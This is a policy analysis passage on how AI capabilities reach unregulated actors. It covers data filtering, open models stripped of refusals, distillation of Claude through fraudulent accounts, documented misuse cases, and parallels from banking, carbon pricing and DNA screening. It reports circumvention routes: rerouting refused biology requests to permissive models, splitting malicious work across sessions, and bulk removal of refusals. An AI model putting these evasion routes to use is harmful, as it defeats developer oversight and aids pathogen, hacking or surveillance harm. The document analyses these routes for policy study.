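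Users can also supply the missing knowledge when they run the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it successfully. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal handling of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But none of the combinations they tested withstood further training and supplied text together.

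The researchers reply that if a search can find the dangerous information, a person could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long technical project, where a novice may have all the papers and still need someone to explain them and work out why an experiment failed. The researchers' multiple-choice questions did not test that kind of help.

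Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to write a scam email. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have.

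The researchers also tried to go beyond keeping the model ignorant by adding documents with false information about biological threats, so that it would learn wrong answers. This failed and often raised the model's test score, perhaps because the false documents still made it more familiar with the subject.

It is also unclear whether these results would hold for a much larger model, which might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, worries that a filtered model could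 lack the knowledge to recognize when someone is using it for harm. This would matter less in an open-weight model, whose refusals anyone can remove, than in a closed model, where refusals can hold.

Even when filtering works, it protects only the models of developers who use it, and an attacker can download an equally capable model from a developer who doesn't.

### One modification and many copies

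The difficulty of breaking a safeguard matters less if only one person has to do it. Suppose that restoring the knowledge filtered out of a model takes $50,000 and a biologist's help. Very few people would do it, but if one of them published the restored model, everyone else could download it. A safeguard in the weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

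People already share models without refusals on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, for a total of about 1,800 accounts after allowing for overlap. Few of the account owners would have duties under the laws that bind frontier developers.

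Making such a model used to require some knowledge of how language models work internally. In late 2025, a programmer released the automated tool that the Financial Times later used. In the 22 months before its release, producers published about 89 originals a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Sixty-one percent of producers have published only one model.

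The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. The 3,500 figure is hard to reconcile with the count by 10a Labs, which implies only about 800 originals made with the tool by early March. His figure may include repackaged copies, or production may have grown very quickly in the spring.

Other counts vary because they measure different things. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms associated with removed safeguards. Such searches also return many irrelevant models. 10a Labs began with 17,727 models and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. It sorted them with an AI model and did not have people check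 the results, so its figures are also approximate.

Copying makes these models difficult to withdraw. Other people repackaged one producer's 192 original models into about 1,800 versions. One account that had repackaged 936 models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs says that copies still circulate elsewhere. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, so removing one of them could slow the spread of new models, but it would do little about those that people have already downloaded.

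The number of altered models is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. About 41 percent of those in 10a Labs' data have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but much less capable than frontier models. Thousands of small chatbots may be less dangerous than one altered copy of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Some people also have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. NPR's examples include security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

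10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud or something similar. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. These projects are evidence of what people want to build, but a project may have no users, and serious criminals are unlikely to publish their tools on GitHub. People who run altered models on their own computers leave no record with the developer, so neither the project counts nor the laboratory tests can establish how much harm these people do.

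## Case reports on transfer to uncovered actors and on misuse

Copying a closed model by querying it leaves a record with the developer, unlike running a downloaded model. Much of the public evidence on how capabilities leave covered developers therefore comes from those developers' own logs. These developers are the alleged victims and compete with the companies they accuse.

### How distillation works

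Large developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model (the teacher) into one's own (the student) takes more effort, and the developer must first get access to the teacher. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The resellers run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

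The distiller then sends the teacher many prompts about a narrow skill, such as coding or data analysis. Each prompt can look innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it, arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts, reveal the distiller. Distillers also want the teacher's reasoning, because it shows the student how to get from a question to an answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

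Finally, the distiller trains the student to reproduce what it has collected. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training reduces this loss:

Loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. If the student assigns it 10 percent, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, but at 90 percent it adds 0.1. Each training step adjusts the student's weights to lower the total loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude do this against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

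Distillation adds to ordinary training but doesn't replace it. If each exchange with the teacher model yields 2,000 tokens, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February 2026 would come to 6.8 billion tokens. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, on getting more out of 20 trillion tokens of training data, about 3,000 times as many. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects blocking distillation to hurt mainly post-training, which refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, depends more on chips.

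### Allegations and replies

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was mostly IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also says it watched MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

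None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

By September, Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude, and reporting much larger numbers of exchanges. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. It also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's.

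These counts are hard to check, and they have changed. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The September figure for exchanges is about five times as high for an overlapping period, but it involves only about 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have found more traffic later or grouped the accounts differently, but nobody outside the company can tell.

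The US government accused Moonshot on 22 July, days after the company unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. On 8 September, the FBI and other American agencies named six Chinese developers that they said had been extracting capabilities from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

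Huang had denied the rumours about K3 the day before Kratsios wrote. He said its gains came from original changes to its architecture, and that it was not a distilled copy of an existing model. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later said American officials' charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law.

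Huang's denial is narrower than it sounds, because a developer could get most of its improvement from a new architecture and still use Claude's answers in post-training. Both sides could therefore be partly right. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper with Ramakrishnan that proposed regulating companies instead of models. 李 reports that Ball attacked K3's release but conceded that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

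*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained there was no evidence for the government's claim. The public evidence is circumstantial. K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But a model could also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web.

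The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so much worse on hacking tests than on general ones. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. That's a reasonable guess, though Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 complicates that explanation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found the defences too hard to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But in Anthropic's private tests, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a few programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. So Zhipu probably got at least some of that skill from its own training or another source. If so, a covered developer that guards its best model well can slow a competitor without stopping it.

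The best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers comes from Reuters. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. I think it is fairly safe to say that Chinese developers distil American models. How much of their progress comes from this is unknown, and we can't work it out from Anthropic's counts of accounts or K3's mistakes about its own name.

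Distillation also gets around the weight-security duty in California's SB 53, because a distiller never touches the weights.

### Papers, staff, leaked weights and rented chips

Published research is the oldest route to uncovered actors and usually a lawful one. For example, Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017. Attack methods spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude carried out attacks with little human help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that every class of attacker the company investigated now works like this. Free software such as PentAGI gives anyone much of the tooling that the spies used to direct Claude.

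Skilled employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent made former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Such moves are usually legal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a new employee brought anything besides their own ability.

Weights can also leak without a break-in. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone with authorized access posted the weights on a public forum. LLaMA was not the most capable model of its day, but the leak shows that when many people have copies, just one of them can make the weights public.

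Renting chips gives uncovered actors the means to build a capability rather than the capability itself. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but for years let them rent the same chips abroad. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, which summarises a Financial Times report. This complied with US export rules because the Trump administration had dropped an earlier rule meant to prevent it. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

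### The autumn 2026 restrictions as a rough test

Both channels narrowed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI got better at blocking distillation. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented chips on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence for large amounts of remote computing that foreign data centres supply to companies headquartered in China.

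The licence requirement starts at roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 750 of them would take about a year to do 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years for 10^26. A company that stayed below the limit could still fine-tune models but would struggle to train a new flagship, unless it could combine several small rentals.

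If uncovered developers depend on these channels, their progress should now slow. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, in a report carried by The Business Times. Reuters, citing The Information, also reported that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Another source said Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

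The remaining claims are forecasts. One of Reuters's sources expected GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and estimated that Kimi K4 might come out around mid-2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the future lag at up to nine months, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six. The article doesn't say who made the nine-month estimate or how.

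The chip rule is unlikely to have caused the delay seen so far, because it took effect on 19 November, late in the month when Zhipu had hoped to release its model, and data centres already renting out chips have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, before the rule, and by Raschka's measure it was only about two months behind. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. No published measurement of the lag yet shows an effect from the safeguards against distillation.

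Other factors could make the gap look wider. Artificial Analysis recently changed how it calculates its index, and Chinese models do worse on some of the tests it added. American companies have also been releasing better models quickly, so a Chinese developer that kept up its old pace would still fall behind. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and projects of that size often run late. Serving customers also takes chips. In July, demand for K3 left Moonshot so short of capacity that it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

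Comparing Moonshot and Alibaba with DeepSeek could show which of these causes matters most. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. DeepSeek trained its models in China on a large stock of older Nvidia chips and has worked with Huawei on Chinese ones. Moonshot and Alibaba should therefore slow down more than DeepSeek in 2027 if rented chips matter most, whereas all three should slow down if distillation does. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is reportedly already having trouble because American models now hide more of their reasoning.

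Even a successful squeeze might not last. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta fits Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, since a distiller blocked by two companies will move to a third. Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so matching one Rubin on that measure would take 25 of Huawei's chips. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the change could leave Chinese developers less exposed to American restrictions later on.

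### Misuse that closed developers detected

A short lag in the spread of capabilities matters only if people use those capabilities to do harm. The best-documented misuse involves closed models. In its account of the November 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic reported about thirty targets and said that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose activities are consistent with Russian state espionage had Claude monitor whether security products could detect its malware, then change and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. In another, criminals stole a company's keys to an AI service and used them to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

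The five biological cases are less clear. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes a painful illness, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military institute was to host the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't sell it. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

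Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Later, the operator wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude, and sent biology questions directly to more permissive models, so one careful developer's refusal hindered the research very little.

In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic believes these weaker models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. This is some evidence that safeguards on closed models reduce harm even when they don't stop a person altogether. The protection would disappear if the researcher could download a model better at biology than Haiku 4.5.

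Three other cases involved poxviruses, venoms and toxins. Claude mostly helped, because the research could also lead to medicines. Anthropic does not treat any of the five cases as a sign that an attack is near. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. The ban did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs local models on the intelligence service's own machines.

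### Misuse of open models

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest recorded harm from open models. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and has it removed, reported that 20,254 AI-generated images had been posted on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. The IWF said offenders could legally download everything they needed, then make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect it.

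In a June 2023 study, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, researchers at Stanford University and the child-protection charity Thorn, found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the files in the abuse communities they sampled. They expected that share to grow. The model they were most concerned about was Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people could adapt with a modest amount of further training. Both studies are now old, and neither shows how many images people made but never shared.

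This harm builds up image by image, so it doesn't require a frontier model or a single disastrous release. Training Stable Diffusion took far less computation than any threshold in California, New York or Illinois, so a law aimed at the largest training runs would never have covered it. This case is a poor guide to biological or hacking risks, because one person with one computer can make an image, but making a pathogen requires a laboratory and an intrusion succeeds only if the target's defences fail.

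### Why the counts cannot be compared

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that criminals prefer closed models for hacking. The number of known cases depends on how much misuse there is and on how likely anyone is to notice it:

Known cases = actual cases × chance of detection

Suppose there are 100 cases of serious misuse on closed models, of which developers detect 30 percent, and 1,000 on open models, of which investigators detect only 1 percent. The public then hears of 30 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, although open models account for ten times as much misuse. With different detection rates, the same counts could arise if closed models accounted for more of the misuse, so we can't infer from the counts alone which kind of model is misused more.

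Closed developers don't see everything their users do either. Some customers use services that keep no record of what they ask, and the chikungunya platform used one to hide its content. A user can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but its safeguards were less effective when he spread the work over many small sessions.

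Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A company that sells a monitored model benefits from showing that monitoring works, though it also has to admit that its product helped criminals. Developers of open-weight models have no monitoring logs to publish, so their silence could mean that misuse is rare or that they can't see it.

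If better classifiers drive attackers from Claude to a downloaded model, recorded cases fall, but the harm may stay the same. Anthropic reports no hacking campaigns using Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what an attacker could get from them. We don't know how many would-be attackers gave up and how many went elsewhere.

Counting harm where it occurs avoids part of this problem. The IWF looks for images regardless of who made them or with which model. Investigators could do something similar with malware or fraud by examining victims' computers, but an attack often leaves little sign of whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

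### Defensive use

Open-weight models also help defenders, and the best-known case is Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, responding took considerable effort and the use of open-weight models. Defenders have to read malicious code and work out how an intruder got in, and their requests can trigger a closed model's safeguards because they resemble an attacker's. With an open-weight model, defenders can work around refusals or remove them, and can keep stolen passwords and customer records on their own machines while examining them.

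One incident can't show how often this happens or whether a closed model with special access for defenders would have done as well. A rule that kept dangerous models from being published would still make break-ins harder to investigate, mainly for defenders without such access, such as a small hospital that has no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

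## Evidence from banking, carbon pricing and DNA synthesis

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured the leakage they cause. Banking and carbon pricing have had rules with similar gaps for much longer, and economists have estimated how much activity moved to uncovered firms. In both cases, the total harm is the sum of what each firm contributes, so a rule that works only partly still reduces it. Companies that make DNA to order are harder to regulate, because one supplier that serves the wrong customer may be enough to cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

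### Bank lending in Britain

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a higher minimum gives it a reason to lend less.

Most countries used the same minimum capital ratio of 8 percent for every bank, but Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate one for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8 to 23 percent between 1998 and 2007. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this variation to study what happens when a rule tightens for some lenders and not others. The FSA's minimums applied to 48 British-owned banks and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to 173 branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate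 British company, while a branch is legally part of its foreign parent and follows the home country's capital rules.

Comparing a bank's lending before and after a change in its minimum could mislead, because the regulator might have raised the minimum in response to bad loans that might have led the bank to cut lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues think this was rare, because the FSA looked mainly at how a bank organised itself and reported its business. They also found that changes in a bank's bad-debt write-offs did not predict changes in its minimum, and they allowed for differences in loan demand using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

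They found that raising a covered bank's minimum capital ratio by a tenth, say from 10 to 11 percent, cut its lending by about 7 percent. Banks reached the new ratio by lending less and did not measurably raise more capital.

To test whether the branches filled the gap, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with covered banks' lending to the same industries. They used only the part of the change in covered lending that changes in the FSA's minimums could predict. This excludes most other reasons why both groups' lending might change, such as a slump in construction. The method assumes that the minimums affected the branches only by changing how much covered banks lent, which is reasonable because the minimums did not apply to the branches.

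For every 1 percent that the rule took off covered banks' lending, the branches' lending rose by about 3 percent. The average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average covered bank, but there were more branches. Leakage was therefore:

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 33 percent

On these averages, the branches did only about a tenth of all the lending, but they offset about a third of the reduction, so the rule achieved about two-thirds of what it would have achieved without them. An uncovered group's current share of a market can therefore be a poor guide to how much of a rule's effect it will offset.

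The extra lending came from the branches. Any response by other covered banks to one another's minimums was too small to detect. Early results from a follow-up study suggested that foreign groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this leakage was larger than leakage between unrelated banks.

Aiyar and colleagues regard one-third as a lower bound, since borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or sell bonds. They expect those routes to matter less, because a lender usually needs local knowledge of the borrower and each loan needs its own contract. The FSA changed minimums one bank at a time, and a bank may cut lending more when it alone faces a higher minimum than when all its covered competitors face the same increase. The sample covers ten years of economic growth in a financial centre with many foreign banks, and Aiyar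 and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other countries.

International bank regulators have since tried to close this gap through reciprocity. Under the Basel III agreement, when one country raises the part of the minimum capital requirement that varies with the economic cycle, other members apply the increase to their own banks' lending in that country, including lending by branches that the host country's regulator can't cover.

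Reciprocity between bank regulators does not cover lenders that aren't banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American mortgage lenders that take no deposits and so escape most bank regulation. These lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks retreated further in places where their regulatory burden had increased more, and the uncovered lenders filled part of the gap.

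In a model from the same study, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of the uncovered lenders' growth and better technology for about 30 percent. The 60 percent is a share of what the uncovered lenders gained, not of what the banks gave up, so it is not a leakage rate. It shows that a rule can account for much, but not all, of an uncovered group's growth.

### Predicted and measured leakage from carbon prices

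A carbon price makes firms pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If it applies in only one state or country, customers may switch to goods made elsewhere, and emissions rise there.

*Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) simulated a carbon price on California's electricity industry that exempted out-of-state producers. It achieved about a third of the emissions reduction of a complete carbon price, at more than twice the cost per tonne. California would therefore bear more than two-thirds of the total cost of complete regulation.

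Leakage accounts for only part of the two-thirds shortfall. Another part consists of reductions that out-of-state plants would have made under a complete rule but had no reason to make under this one. An exemption causes both kinds of loss. It is also unusually easy to replace one plant's electricity with another's, because transmission lines already connect the plants and customers can't tell where their power came from.

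Predicted leakage from heavy industry was also high. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* derives formulas for estimating leakage from an industry's characteristics. For steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, it estimates leakage of 25 to 30 percent or much more, unless producers become cleaner.

Measured results under that scheme have been more encouraging. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar ones outside it. The covered firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of business and no sign that they outsourced production to uncovered firms or countries.

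The French firms mostly cut emissions by investing in cleaner production, so they left little unmet demand for uncovered competitors to supply. In Fowlie's simulation and the steel estimate, the rule makes covered firms' output more expensive, and customers switch to uncovered producers.

The good result may also be partly due to the rule being mild. The study covers the scheme's early years, when emission allowances were fairly cheap and manufacturers got most of them free, so they had little reason to move. The study also measured French manufacturers, while Fowlie's simulation covered California power stations, so the measurement doesn't refute the simulation.

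### How a border charge extends coverage

As the EU phases out free allowances, it is phasing in a charge on imports. Since January 2026, the charge has applied to steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. If allowances cost €80 a tonne and making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European steelmaker would pay €160 for those emissions once the charge applies in full in 2034. An importer of the same steel from a country without a carbon price would also pay €160. If the foreign steelmaker had already paid €50 for those emissions at home, the importer would owe €110.

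The charge removes the advantage of being outside the rule, at least for steel sold in Europe. It can also give foreign steelmakers a reason to cut their emissions, because importers pay less if they can document lower emissions. The EU needs no authority over those steelmakers, because it collects the charge from importers.

The border charge still doesn't cover steel that a foreign producer sells at home or to a third country. Producers can also rearrange their sales without changing what they make. California's carbon market, which began charging for emissions in 2013, covers imported electricity, so it has something like a border charge in the industry that Fowlie studied. But a power company in a neighbouring state could assign its hydroelectric power to California and sell its coal power elsewhere. California's imports would look cleaner, but total emissions would stay the same.

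### DNA made to order

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make it to specification. A careful company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This screening began voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s.

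Many of the larger suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol and has said its members account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. Nothing compels the other suppliers to screen, or the members to screen well. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, points out that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. Gammack runs a company that screens and would gain from a law that binds his less careful competitors, but his account of their incentives is still convincing.

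ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 percent of DNA synthesis suppliers are in China, beyond the reach of American law. It argues that a single under-regulated supplier can defeat the screening system for everyone. In this weakest-link case, the average quality of screening is a poor measure of safety.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA suppliers by ordering the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin. They obtained all of it, according to UNMC, a medical university in Nebraska. Nearly all the suppliers failed to stop the orders. Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, writes in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that these included suppliers that check for hazardous sequences.

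The test found a different weakness from the one ChinaTalk warns about. The main problem was that screening didn't work, so legally requiring every remaining supplier to screen in the same way would have made little difference. Screening may have improved since 2023. Making a virus from the material also takes laboratory skill, which the test did not measure.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The 80 percent coverage target counts companies rather than sales, which makes sense when an attacker can use the smallest supplier as well as the largest.

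If 80 percent of suppliers screen and each catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would hardly ever fail. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That uncertainty is more useful if suppliers report the orders they catch, because an attacker whose refused order brings the police may get only one attempt. Even incomplete screening could then deter him.

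### Whom the American DNA rules bind in 2026

The United States has so far used conditions on research funding to require DNA synthesis screening. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that met the framework's requirements. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

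The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also run tests like the one in 2023. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

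The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers will presumably seek certification to keep their university customers, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. Since someone planning an attack could pay with private money, the policy's value depends largely on whether suppliers apply the same checks to all customers, which it encourages but doesn't require.

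The policy also covers desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't approved. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a *Science* report in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that machines already in use are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require them to. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any. In the same report, Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work.

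Congress could extend the duty to every supplier in the American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. NTI wants legislators to combine it with a House bill so that the law covers suppliers whether or not the buyer has federal money. Neither bill has become law yet.

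### Standards that spread through large markets

Besides causing leakage, a partial rule can lead uncovered firms to adopt it themselves. The usual example is California's vehicle standards. Federal law has long let California set stricter emission limits than the rest of the country if it gets federal permission, and lets other states copy them. Californians buy so many cars that manufacturers often found it cheaper to build one model to the state's standard than to make a dirtier version for other states. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995.

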